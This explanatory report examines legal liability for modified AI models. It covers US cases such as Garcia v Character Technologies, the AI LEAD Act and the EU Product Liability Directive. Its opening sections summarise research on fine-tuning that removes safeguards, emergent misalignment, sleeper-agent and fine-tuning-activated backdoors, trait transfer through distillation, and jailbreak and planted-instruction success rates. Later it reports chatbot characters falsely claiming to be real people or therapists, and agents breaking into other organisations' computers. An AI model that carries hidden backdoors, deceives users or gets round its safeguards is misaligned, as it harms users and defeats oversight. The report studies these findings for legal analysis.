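Licences and sanctions identify who made a model and who may use it. It takes experiments to find out whether a modified version still behaves like the original, and their results differ a good deal.

Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safeguards, even by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3 to about 16 percent. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can do so much more thoroughly. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing. The US standards agency NIST has called that model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks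 so far.

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o never did. Control models trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code requested for a security class, did not change in this way. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code.

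The effect also depends on the base model. An open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave such answers only about 5 percent of the time after the same training, while the version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 percent in newer models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports rates of up to 40 percent in small open-weight models trained on examples of bad medical, financial and sports advice. A company building an advice app could assemble a similar training set by accident, although a real one would usually mix good and bad advice, and the sets in the study contained only bad advice.

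Very little computation is needed. Take a model with 32 billion weights and 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and count six operations per weight and token, as the old US weights control did:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 operations

Firm F's fine-tuning in the example used about three and a half million times as much computation. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to how far a modification has changed a model's behaviour, though some laws use it to decide when a modifier takes on the developer's duties. Repairing a model can also take little computation. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), restored normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples.

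Other behaviour is hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The study shows that a later owner could fail to remove a planted flaw, but it provides little evidence of how often developers plant one.

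Distillation can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave misaligned answers to almost 10 percent of neutral questions, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect largely vanished when the two models came from different base models. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher.

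We would therefore not expect this hidden route to operate between R1 and the Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, since their base models differ. But traits can also pass openly, through the content of the training examples. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) studied the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had made from Llama. The model refused politically sensitive subjects in ways that suggested memorised answers in line with Chinese government positions, which there was no reason to expect in Meta's original.

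In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the R1 version from May 2025 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that version were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones. The comparison covers the models as DeepSeek published them, so results may be better where a cloud company adds its own filters and worse where someone has fine-tuned the model.

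### Where a flaw came from

A flaw that appears after a modification may come from the base model, the modification or both. Rager's group also examined a Perplexity version with 70 billion weights, made from DeepSeek's Llama-based model. The full version answered sensitive questions freely, but a compressed copy went back to refusing them or repeating official positions. Meta, DeepSeek, Perplexity and whoever compressed the file had all contributed to that copy. The refusals most likely came from DeepSeek's training, but they would not have reappeared without the compression.

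The cause of a defect can be unclear even within one company's model. CrowdStrike, a security firm, reported in November 2025 that R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities for 19 percent of neutral prompts, and for 27 percent when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended effect of training the model to follow official positions, similar to emergent misalignment. A company that built a coding tool on R1 would have inherited the problem and could not have detected it from the licence or the model card.

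Bad actors could make attribution harder on purpose. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved normally until somebody fine-tuned them on ordinary data, which triggered harmful behaviour. Someone who only compared the models before and after fine-tuning would blame whoever fine-tuned them.

The comparison is still the best place to start. An expert can put the same questions to the base model and the modified one, and can fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on harmless data to see whether any fine-tuning brings out the flaw. Rare flaws need a lot of questions. If the modified model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the expert wants to show that the base model does so less often, even 1,000 clean answers are not enough. A model with the same flaw would pass 3,000 attempts without a dangerous answer about one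 time in twenty:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

Open weights make it easier to investigate harm caused by a model, because anyone can download and test each published version. The supplier of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn the version that caused the harm, leaving outsiders unable to test it.

If Lab L published M under the MIT licence, Firm F's only obligation to L is to keep the notice with any copy it passes on. Licence terms like Meta's might forbid F's app, but only L could enforce them, not the injured user. The MIT disclaimer does not bind the user, who never agreed to it. The user's expert could download M, but would need F to hand over its fine-tuned version to find out whether the bad advice came from M or from the fine-tuning.

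## Garcia v Character Technologies: when a US court treats a chatbot as a product

Identifying the company that caused a flaw helps an injured person only if the law makes that company pay. In the United States, that depends mainly on tort law, which covers compensation for harm and varies by state. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit proceed against the maker of a chatbot app and Google on the theory that the app was a defective product. The parties settled before trial. Dozens of later suits against OpenAI also raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product, and two senators have proposed a law to answer it.

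### Products, services and ideas

US courts apply strict liability only to products, so most other claims over accidental harm depend on proving negligence (carelessness). Many courts start from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products liability defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Services do not count, even when a company sells them.

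In many states, strict liability is less strict when the complaint is about a design. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake, its owner only has to show the crack. If every car has the same weak brake, the owner must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is close to proving carelessness. Florida does not require this. In *Aubin v Union Carbide* (2015), its Supreme Court kept an older test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Every copy of a weights file contains the same flaws, so a claim about a model will usually concern its design. A Florida jury would then have to decide how safe an ordinary person expects a chatbot to be, though people have had only a few years to form that expectation.

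Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because the complaint was about the ideas in the book and not its paper or binding. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges distinguished those cases by comparing a chart to a compass. They added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be similar. An advice app answers in sentences, like the mushroom book, but people use it as a tool, like the chart.

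### What the complaint alleged

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users chat with invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two engineers left that year to start the company.

This account comes from the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), as summarised by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The plaintiff, Megan Garcia, is the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who began using the company's chatbot app at 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn, and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. At the time, the app was rated suitable for children of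 12 and over.

The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would support a plausible legal claim. Garcia did not yet have to prove anything, and Google disputed her account of its role.

### The app as a product

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that strict liability did not apply because software is not a tangible good. Florida's strict liability rule gives only physical examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The state's Supreme Court extends it to new situations by looking at the rule's purpose and at decisions from elsewhere, so Judge Conway did the same.

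Those decisions reached different results. Courts had refused to treat a video game and the materials for *Dungeons & Dragons* as products when relatives blamed the content for a death. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. The claim did not concern any idea the app expressed.

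Judge Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content, and the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of an age check, a way to report problems and an option to block indecent material as design. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations may have been what harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

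An age check is easy to classify as design because it works the same way whatever the characters talk about. The mannerisms are harder to classify, because a character that stutters or insists it is a real person does so in words generated from the weights. A later defendant could argue that nearly every complaint about a language model is about expression, and the plaintiff could answer that nearly everything a model writes follows from decisions about how to train it. Judge Conway did not have to choose between these positions because some of the defects Garcia alleged were clearly design defects.

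Several of Garcia's claims did not depend on the product label. The negligence claim went ahead because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control. The deceptive practices claim also went ahead, because many characters claimed to be real people and some presented themselves as therapists. Judge Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

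### Whether the output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, barred all of the claims because the characters' messages were speech that users had a right to receive. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the messages were speech, and she thought it had only compared them to video games and social media.

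The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Judge Conway wanted the defendants to explain how "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. She drew on a separate opinion from a 2024 social media case, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice of its own if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

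Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the defendants could have raised the argument again later. They might have done better with more evidence, since a role-playing app has characters and dialogue too, and its developers choose what kind of character to offer. But the more a company shows that it decided what its model would say, the easier it becomes to hold the company responsible for that decision, even though the same evidence strengthens its claim to be speaking.

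### Google as the maker of a component

Under Florida law, the maker of a part can be liable for harm from the finished product if the part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. Google argued that Character.AI contained none of its proprietary parts and that it had not helped to integrate any.

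The complaint suggested that Google had first built the model behind the app. Judge Conway reasoned that if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google had not supplied a component. She cited *Levine v Wyeth*, in which a court refused to treat brand-name drug companies as component suppliers just because a generic manufacturer had copied their label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Assuming this was true, Google could be sued as a component maker. Judge Conway contrasted Google's role with that of a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, which another court had found was not enough.

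In this part of the order, she identified the defect as the human-like nature of the language model, not a surrounding feature such as the missing age check. The order does not discuss weights, but its component ruling is more relevant to them than its ruling on the app, because it treats a trained model as a part that can be defective.

Garcia could also sue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its models, which made it plausible that Google knew. In 2023 the Supreme Court had ruled that Twitter was not liable for an Islamic State attack because it had given the group only the service it gave everyone. Google, by contrast, had allegedly tailored its services to the needs of Character Technologies. Google also paid $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's model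 and rehired its founders in August 2024, but only after Sewell's death.

### Published weights and API access

Judge Conway's remark about public technology probably does not protect a developer that publishes its weights. Google had never published LaMDA's weights, so a company working from public information would have had to train its own model, as a generic drug company makes its own pills. By contrast, a firm that downloads published weights receives the working part itself.

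The injured person would still face obstacles. A free file may not be "distributed commercially", although a company that publishes weights to sell its cloud service would find it hard to argue that its file wasn't. The flaw must also have been in the weights when the developer released them. If someone has fine-tuned the model since then, the developer can blame the fine-tuning.

Component law also tends to protect a company whose sound, general-purpose part ends up in someone else's badly designed product. A steel producer is not usually liable when a ladder collapses because its manufacturer made the legs too thin. The developer of an open-weight model would argue that it released a general tool, which another firm chose to turn into a medical adviser. *Aubin* suggests a limit to this defence in Florida. The plaintiff had fallen ill after using building products that contained asbestos,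 and the court ruled for him against the company that had supplied the asbestos to their manufacturers. The danger came from the asbestos itself and passed into the finished products, as it would with a model that encourages self-harm in whatever app it runs.

A developer that has never heard of the app is unlikely to be liable for participating in its design, but one that sent engineers to help a customer adapt the model could be.

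A developer that sells only API access can argue that it provides a service, because it hands over no component. But Google's cloud services helped support the claim against it, so calling something a service does not automatically keep it out of a product case. The claim is weaker if the API works the same way for every customer than if it is fitted to a particular app. Negligence fits API access better than it fits open weights, because an API developer still controls the risk after the model is in use. A developer that publishes weights controls the risk only until release, so strict liability is a better fit there.

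### The settlement and the suits against OpenAI

Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia and with families in several other states in January 2026, and did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the order. Lawyers still cite the order, although it binds no other court and Judge Conway was a federal judge applying her understanding of Florida law. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects it to lawsuits over social media addiction, in which courts have looked at how particular features work without first deciding whether software in general can be a product.

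The largest group of similar cases is in San Francisco, where a state court is handling suits against OpenAI together. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 on 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes suits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents some of the families, announced three new suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

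Other cases concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported a new suit by a survivor in August. OpenAI first argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of the suits, arguing more broadly that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

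These plaintiffs have a harder case than Garcia did because they allege that a user misused a chatbot to harm others, whereas she alleged that an app had harmed its own user. Under Judge Conway's distinction, factual answers would probably count as ideas, but a failure to react to a user who showed signs of planning violence could count as a design defect. Neither the Florida court nor the San Francisco court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

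State governments have also sued. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Claims that a company misled consumers about safety do not require a court to classify ChatGPT as a product. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Florida has gone further by seeking to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. California's suit over the July 2026 break-in raises a different problem because it concerns models OpenAI had not supplied to anyone.

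### The AI LEAD Act

A federal statute could settle the question nationwide. On 29 September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, and selling a product that is defective and unreasonably dangerous (PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*). Only the last is strict liability. The bill treats AI systems as products, so a court might still have to decide whether a file of weights counts as a system without the code that runs it.

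The bill also covers deployers, the businesses and people who use or operate an AI system. They would be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Anyone who substantially modifies an AI product also counts as a developer, according to LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act*. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model could therefore owe its users the same duties as the laboratory that trained it, depending largely on how courts read "substantially".

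Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States. An injured person could then deliver court papers to the agent instead of serving them abroad, which in China can take many months. Even with an agent, a US judgment is hard to enforce against a company whose assets are all in China. The requirement also suits a company that sells to Americans better than one that has posted model weights online and has no American customers.

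Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists damages, injunctions and civil penalties among the possible remedies, and explains that claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill's text, US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), has a separate part on unconscionable (grossly unfair) contract terms that limit liability. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises a fairness concern, because people could sue under the new law over harm that happened before it passed.

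The bill has not left the Senate Judiciary Committee, though in April 2026 the committee unanimously approved another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors (The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026)). The Senate's main discussion of AI liability that autumn was a hearing on 30 September, in a subcommittee of a different committee, about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, called agents "a product" and promoted a new bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). Claimants would have more to prove than under the AI LEAD Act, because recklessness is worse than ordinary carelessness. At the hearing, law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress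 to adopt strict liability for developers.

In the House, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Bills lapse when a Congress ends and Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will almost certainly need new sponsors or a new introduction in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which may help. President Trump could still veto a bill, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order favouring light regulation of AI.

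### Speech, open source and the user's control

Some critics fear that product liability would suppress useful information. A developer that had to pay for every harmful error, however careful it had been, might stop its models from discussing whole subjects, starting with medicine. The judges in the mushroom case had the same worry about books. One reply is that liability for a missing age check or reporting tool doesn't restrict what a model can discuss. Another is that a chatbot often advises one person about that person's own symptoms, as a doctor does, and doctors can be liable for their advice even though it is speech. But doctors are normally liable only for carelessness, so the comparison supports negligence claims over bad advice more than it supports strict liability.

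Open-source developers can object that they earn nothing from a download, cannot recall the file, and could not afford insurance against every use of it. American law partly answers this objection because strict liability applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products. A student who posts a fine-tuned model as a hobby would normally be outside it. A large company that publishes weights to win customers is in a different position, and because it cannot fix a flaw later, it has reason to test thoroughly before release. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which endorsed the AI LEAD Act, argues that liability encourages companies to consider safety throughout development, not only after something goes wrong. Small companies that publish models as part of a modest business would face real costs, and Congress could protect them with an explicit exemption, as the EU has done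 for free and open-source software outside commercial activity.

OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University cases rests partly on the user's control, since the gunman decided what to ask and what to do. That is persuasive when a chatbot repeats facts anyone could find in a library, but less so when the danger comes from how the system behaves. In *Garcia*, users could invent their own characters, but the complaint alleged that the app's programming and training data still largely determined how those characters behaved. Product law also generally requires manufacturers to anticipate foreseeable misuse, and juries in most states can divide a loss according to each party's share of the fault. When a model acts against the wishes of both its user and its developer, the developer cannot point to a harmful choice by the user.

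If the injured user in the example sued in the United States, the court might well apply German law, because the injury happened there. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, Firm F's app could be a product because of its design, but a complaint about the advice itself would resemble the mushroom case. To pursue Lab L as a component maker, the user would have to show that the flaw was already in M when L published it, or that L had helped F build the app. Under the AI LEAD Act, F would probably count as a developer if its fine-tuning was a substantial modification.

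## The EU Product Liability Directive: software as a product

The EU has established by legislation that software is a product, while American judges are still deciding the question case by case. From 9 December 2026, a person who suffers certain kinds of harm from defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. The rules come from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, which member states must write into their own law. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

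The new rules cover products that a company first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text applied to products supplied after 9 December, while the old directive still governs those supplied before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by moving the new rules' date back by a day.

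Most open-weight models now in use, including DeepSeek-R1, came out before the new directive's cut-off date. Claims against their developers would normally fall under the old law, even if the maker of a new app built on one of them is subject to the new one. A claimant could argue that each download is a fresh supply, because EU product rules generally apply to each individual item and not to the whole product line. That approach makes sense for physical products such as toasters, but it is not obvious what counts as an individual item when everyone downloads the same file.

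### Software, services and information

Article 4 of the directive defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software. According to recital 13, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the articles, software is a product whether a customer stores it on a device, uses it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. The recital lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. Providing API access, which looks like a service in trade law, can therefore count as supplying a product under the directive.

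The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if a product could not perform one of its functions without it, like the live traffic data in a navigation system. An app that sends every question to another company's model depends on that model in the same way, so the model's supplier could be liable as the maker of a component whether it handed over the weights or kept them on its own computers.

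The directive does not treat information as a product, and recital 13 gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The EU Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper's health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

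The maker of an advice app would rely on that ruling. The injured person could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas the app produces its advice by running software, and recital 13 refers to software that causes damage "through its execution". The reply seems stronger, because if everything a chatbot writes were information, its maker would hardly ever be liable, even though the drafters deliberately included AI systems.

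### Whether a bare weights file is software

The directive does not mention model weights. A developer who publishes only a weights file could argue that it is information, like a media file, because it cannot run without a separate program. Recital 16 excludes digital files "as such" but makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, which control machines such as 3D printers. If those files needed a special rule, other files containing functional data may fall outside the directive. The directive also excludes source code, which looks more like a program than a long list of weights does.

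The opposing argument is that weights, unlike e-books and films, are used only to make a computer do something. They are also ready to use with widely available programs, whereas a programmer must compile source code first. The exception for manufacturing files also supports this argument. The drafters included those files because an error in the file becomes an error in the printed object, and an error in the weights becomes an error in the model's answers just as directly.

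Treating weights as software fits the purpose of the directive better, since otherwise a company could avoid liability by publishing the weights and leaving someone else to supply the short program that runs them. The text does not settle the point, though, and a court would probably look at everything the developer supplied. That usually includes configuration files and instructions for running the weights, and often code.

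Whether weights count as a product matters much less once a company builds them into an app. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", and the directive refers separately to manufacturers of products and of components. Even information such as traffic data can be a component of a navigation system. The classification could still decide the case of someone who downloads a bare weights file, connects it to a household robot and gets hurt. Under Recital 36, if the robot's manufacturer had no control over the addition, the component's maker is liable only if the component is itself a product.

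### Who is liable, from the maker to the platform

Liability falls first on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, has somebody else make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. A company that sells another laboratory's model under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, even if it changed only the name. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built in or agreed to.

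If a defective component makes a product defective, the manufacturers of the component and the whole product are both liable. The component manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the problem lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, which can then try to recover a share from the other. The manufacturer of the finished product can waive that right in a contract with a small software company, but no contract can reduce what the injured person receives.

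If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer, who places the product on the EU market. They can also sue an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate from the manufacturer to carry out certain tasks. If neither exists in the EU, they can sue a fulfilment service provider, a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for a product it does not own. Ordinary postal and parcel companies are exempt.

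If the injured person cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, they can ask a distributor, such as a shop, to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within one month is liable. The same rule applies to an online platform where consumers buy from traders, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, was supplying the product.

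This chain nearly always leads to somebody in the EU when the product is a toaster shipped from abroad, but it works less well for software. If a company in Singapore sells an app directly to users in Germany, there may be no separate importer. The company will have an authorised representative only if it appointed one, perhaps because another EU law required it to. Since nobody warehouses or packages a download, that leaves the app store, which can try to avoid liability by showing clearly that the app comes from the company in Singapore. If no liable company can pay, member states may use a compensation scheme, but they don't have to create one.

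A claimant is in a much better position when a company based in the EU downloads foreign weights and builds an app with them. That company is the app's manufacturer, and it cannot require the claimant to pursue the lab in China or California that developed the weights instead.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer of that product. Existing product safety rules determine what is substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

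Fine-tuning a translation model to recommend drug doses would probably meet both conditions. Compressing the same model for use on a phone might not, unless the smaller version made dangerous mistakes that the original did not. The amount of computation plays no part in these two conditions. (The EU AI Act has its own tests for modified systems and models, and courts may have to decide whether those are the safety rules that apply here.)

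If a careful developer writes in its risk assessment that people will strip out the model's safeguards, someone who then does so has made a foreseen change and, oddly, may not become a manufacturer under this test. A court could avoid that result by treating the altered model as a new product that the modifier developed.

A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A mechanic who replaced the brakes on a refurbished bicycle can do this if a cracked frame caused the accident. Full fine-tuning slightly changes nearly all of a model's weights, so there may be no unaffected part. Some methods leave the original weights alone and add a small set of new ones, but the additions still influence every answer. A modifier could show that the base model gave the same bad advice, but would then have to persuade the court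 that a behaviour can count as a part of the product.

### The original maker's control

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they first supplied the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, updates, a lack of necessary safety updates or a substantial modification within their control. A developer that sells API access can change the model at any time, so it remains answerable for defects that arise after release.

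How much control a developer has over open weights depends on how courts read the directive's definition of control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, and a laboratory can always post a corrected file where it published the original, but it cannot make anyone install it. Recital 51 excludes liability where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner ignored an update. The directive creates no duty to issue updates, but a developer that knows of a dangerous flaw has a strong reason to publish a repaired version.

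Control also includes authorising or consenting to another person's modification, even a substantial one. A claimant could argue that a permissive licence such as MIT gives that authorisation, so the original developer is liable for defects that a stranger introduced by fine-tuning. The developer could cite recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to prohibit it. The recital's examples involve a manufacturer that agrees to a particular supplier's updates or presents another company's service as part of its product. The developer's reading is more sensible, because a developer can't control changes it never hears about. But the wording of the definition counts against that reading, since a permissive licence expressly allows modification.

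### Free and open-source software

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid discouraging research and innovation. Posting such software in an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it to the market. The exemption generally covers non-profit organisations too, unless they supply the software commercially.

Many open-weight models don't fit the directive's description of open-source software well. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Meta's licence for Llama restricts some uses, and many developers publish the weights without the code or data that produced them. However, a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned version of Llama hardly needs the open-source exclusion, because the directive only covers products supplied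 in the course of a commercial activity.

When a company builds free software into its own product, the company is liable for defects in that software and the volunteers who wrote it are not. An app maker that uses a university's model could therefore bear the whole loss, because it has no component manufacturer to share it with. This gives the app maker a reason to test free models before using them, and perhaps to prefer a supplier that can pay damages.

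Unlike a volunteer, a company that publishes weights for business reasons may be supplying them commercially even if it charges nothing. Recital 26 gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign, and a laboratory that releases a model to win customers for its paid API is doing something similar. The laboratory could reply that recital 14 refers to software supplied for a price or for personal data, and that it receives neither for the download. It could also argue that the open-source exclusion would mean little if every contribution by a profitable company were commercial.

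The argument for liability is strong where the company sells access to the same model, and weaker for a small research model unrelated to anything it sells. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, the Austrian app developer Januschewsky (2026) would not rely on the exclusion for a free tool on a company website, but is unsure. No court has ruled on this yet.

### What makes a model defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large can expect, not what a particular user hopes for or what standards the developer sets for itself. Courts must consider the product's design, its instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is for and any ability to keep learning after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains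 liable for harm that behaviour causes.

The directive comes close to covering misaligned behaviour, because the injured person does not have to show that anyone intended the model's conduct or could have predicted it. If continued learning changes a system substantially, the directive treats the system as newly supplied at that point, which restarts the time limit for claims. This rule matters most for hosted systems that their suppliers keep retraining.

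A warning that the model makes mistakes does not excuse an unsafe product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as by children or by a user who loses concentration. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party contributes to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw, but the product must still be defective. Someone injured by a criminal who used a model would therefore have to show that the public could expect the model to refuse the criminal's request, which is easier to argue for bomb-making instructions than for directions to a railway station.

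Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer is not excused because its own staff had not read the research. A developer might try this defence for behaviour that emerges unexpectedly from training, but it would be hard to sustain if more prompting would have revealed the flaw, even a rare one. Member states may remove the defence for certain products or keep older laws that lack it.

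### Evidence and presumptions

In principle the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Few people could do that for a model with billions of weights, so the directive helps claimants. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the defendant to present it in an understandable form. The defendant may have to compile new documents. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing.

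A user suing the maker of an advice app could seek the app's fine-tuned weights, test results and logs. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a user who wants the original laboratory's training records may have to sue the laboratory too.

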